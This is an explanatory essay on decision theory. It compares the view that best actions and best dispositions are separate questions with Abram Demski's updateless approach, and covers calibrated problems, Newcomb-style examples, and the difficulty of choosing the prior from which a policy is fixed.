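Some philosophers would say that the resolute and sophisticated choosers don't really disagree. William MacAskill argues that the best action and the best disposition are separate matters, and that an agent with the best disposition may sometimes perform an irrational action. Cole Wyeth similarly treats action theory, policy theory and agent theory as different fields. Action theory covers what to do, assuming the chooser affects the world only through its actions. Policy theory covers which policy to design when others may learn about it. Agent theory covers which program or machine to build, including how it runs. He thinks action theory has proved by far the most useful.

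In one version of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent and the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time. He puts a million dollars in the large box only if he expects the agent to leave the small box, which holds 1,000 dollars, whether or not it sees the million. An agent that always leaves the small box nearly always gets the million, but one time in a hundred it finds the large box empty and gets nothing. According to the different-questions view, its policy was the best one to have, but leaving the 1,000 dollars was still a mistake.

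Abram Demski, who works on updateless theories, rejects this division. Its supporters describe a decision problem as a state of belief and a list of actions, such as "the large box is empty; take the small one or leave it". Demski thinks this leaves out how the agent got into that situation. He defines a decision problem as a function that takes the agent's whole decision procedure as input and returns what happens and how good it is. Calculating the result may involve running the procedure several times, for example once when the predictor imagines the agent looking at an empty box and again when the agent really looks.

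This definition lets us check whether a given agent can be in a given problem. In the *smoking lesion* problem, a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, and smoking itself is harmless. The usual verdict is that causal theory recommends smoking. But if the people in the statistics followed causal theory, as the agent does, they would all smoke with or without the lesion, and smoking would not be a sign of cancer. The probabilities given in the problem would then be wrong for such agents. Demski calls a problem calibrated for a procedure if the beliefs the problem supplies match what happens when that procedure runs. He thinks it is unfair to criticise a theory for its answer in a problem that isn't calibrated for it.

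The two-box problem passes this test if the predictor is allowed to ask what the agent would do after observations it never actually makes. A stricter test would require a simulated agent to consider that it might be simulated. An agent that updates on its observations can then often find the best action too. Demski prefers the looser test because it covers more problems, and under that test the best procedure is the updateless one.

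His definition is an improvement for comparing theories, but it doesn't by itself show that the agent should leave the 1,000 dollars. That conclusion also requires judging a procedure by its average result over the whole problem, and an agent in front of an empty box can ask why that average should matter now. Demski answers that an agent is a collection of decisions with a shared purpose, so good advice shouldn't set some of its decisions against others. This is persuasive if the agent cares equally about every way the problem could have gone. But he allows that an agent might care only about the world that turns out to be real, and such an agent could reasonably refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging.

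### Which prior should fix the policy?

An updateless agent's choices also depend on the prior it uses to rank policies. Unlike an agent that updates, it can't act on its present beliefs and forget how it arrived at them, which Demski considers a drawback of the theory.

In ordinary learning, evidence limits the damage that a bad prior does to an updateless agent. Suppose the agent starts out nearly certain that a coin always lands heads, then sees it land tails half the time in a thousand tosses. If it then chooses a policy for the next toss, both possible results come after the same thousand observations, so the agent weighs them by the odds it would have reached by updating.

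The problem arises when a policy affects more than one world and the evidence tells the agent which one it is in. Suppose the agent's prior gives probability p to world A and the rest to world B. In A, a predictor pays the agent Z dollars if it would give away 100 dollars on learning that it was in B. The agent then gets conclusive evidence that it is in B. If it still maximises expected dollars under its prior, it gives away the 100 dollars whenever pZ is greater than 100(1 − p).

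| Prior probability of world A | The agent pays in B if Z is above |
|---|---|
| 10% | 900 dollars |
| 50% | 100 dollars |
| 90% | 11.11 dollars |
| 99% | 1.01 dollars |

If the agent initially assigned A a probability of 99 per cent only out of ignorance, it will give away 100 dollars for a 2-dollar prize in a world it now knows isn't real. More evidence won't stop it, because it already took into account that such evidence might arrive when it chose the policy. A resolute agent has the same problem if it made its plan with bad information.

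Choosing a standpoint also means choosing how much mathematics the agent knows. In a version of counterfactual mugging, a distant digit of π replaces the coin, and the agent is asked to pay if the digit is odd and may receive money if it is even. Before calculating the digit, the agent gives each possibility a probability of one half, and paying may be the better policy. If the prior includes all of arithmetic and the digit is odd, the even case has probability zero and the agent refuses. If the prior includes very little mathematics, the agent may be unable to work out what its policies would lead to.

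An obvious fix is for the agent to choose its policy from a later standpoint, such as after it has learned basic science and mathematics. This avoids the worst effects of early ignorance, but the agent gives up whatever it could have gained from predictors whose decisions depended on what it would do from the earlier standpoint. If it moves the standpoint forward after every observation, it is updating again.

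Demski mentions another repair, called open-minded updatelessness. The agent treats its prior as part of what it currently believes, so it can revise the prior when it discovers possibilities it had never considered. It then follows the policy that is best under the revised prior. This helps an agent that gave world B a low probability because it had overlooked most of the ways B could come about. The agent needs a way to tell such a discovery from ordinary evidence that B is real, because revising the prior for ordinary evidence would again amount to updating.

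He also explores treating some uncertainty about the world as uncertainty about what to care about. The agent divides the possible worlds into groups and rules out a policy only if another would be better for some group and worse for none. If all worlds form one group, the result is ordinary updateless choice. If A and B are separate groups, paying helps A and hurts B, so the agent may do either. It no longer has to give away 100 dollars because of a mistaken prior, but it needs another reason to choose between paying and refusing.
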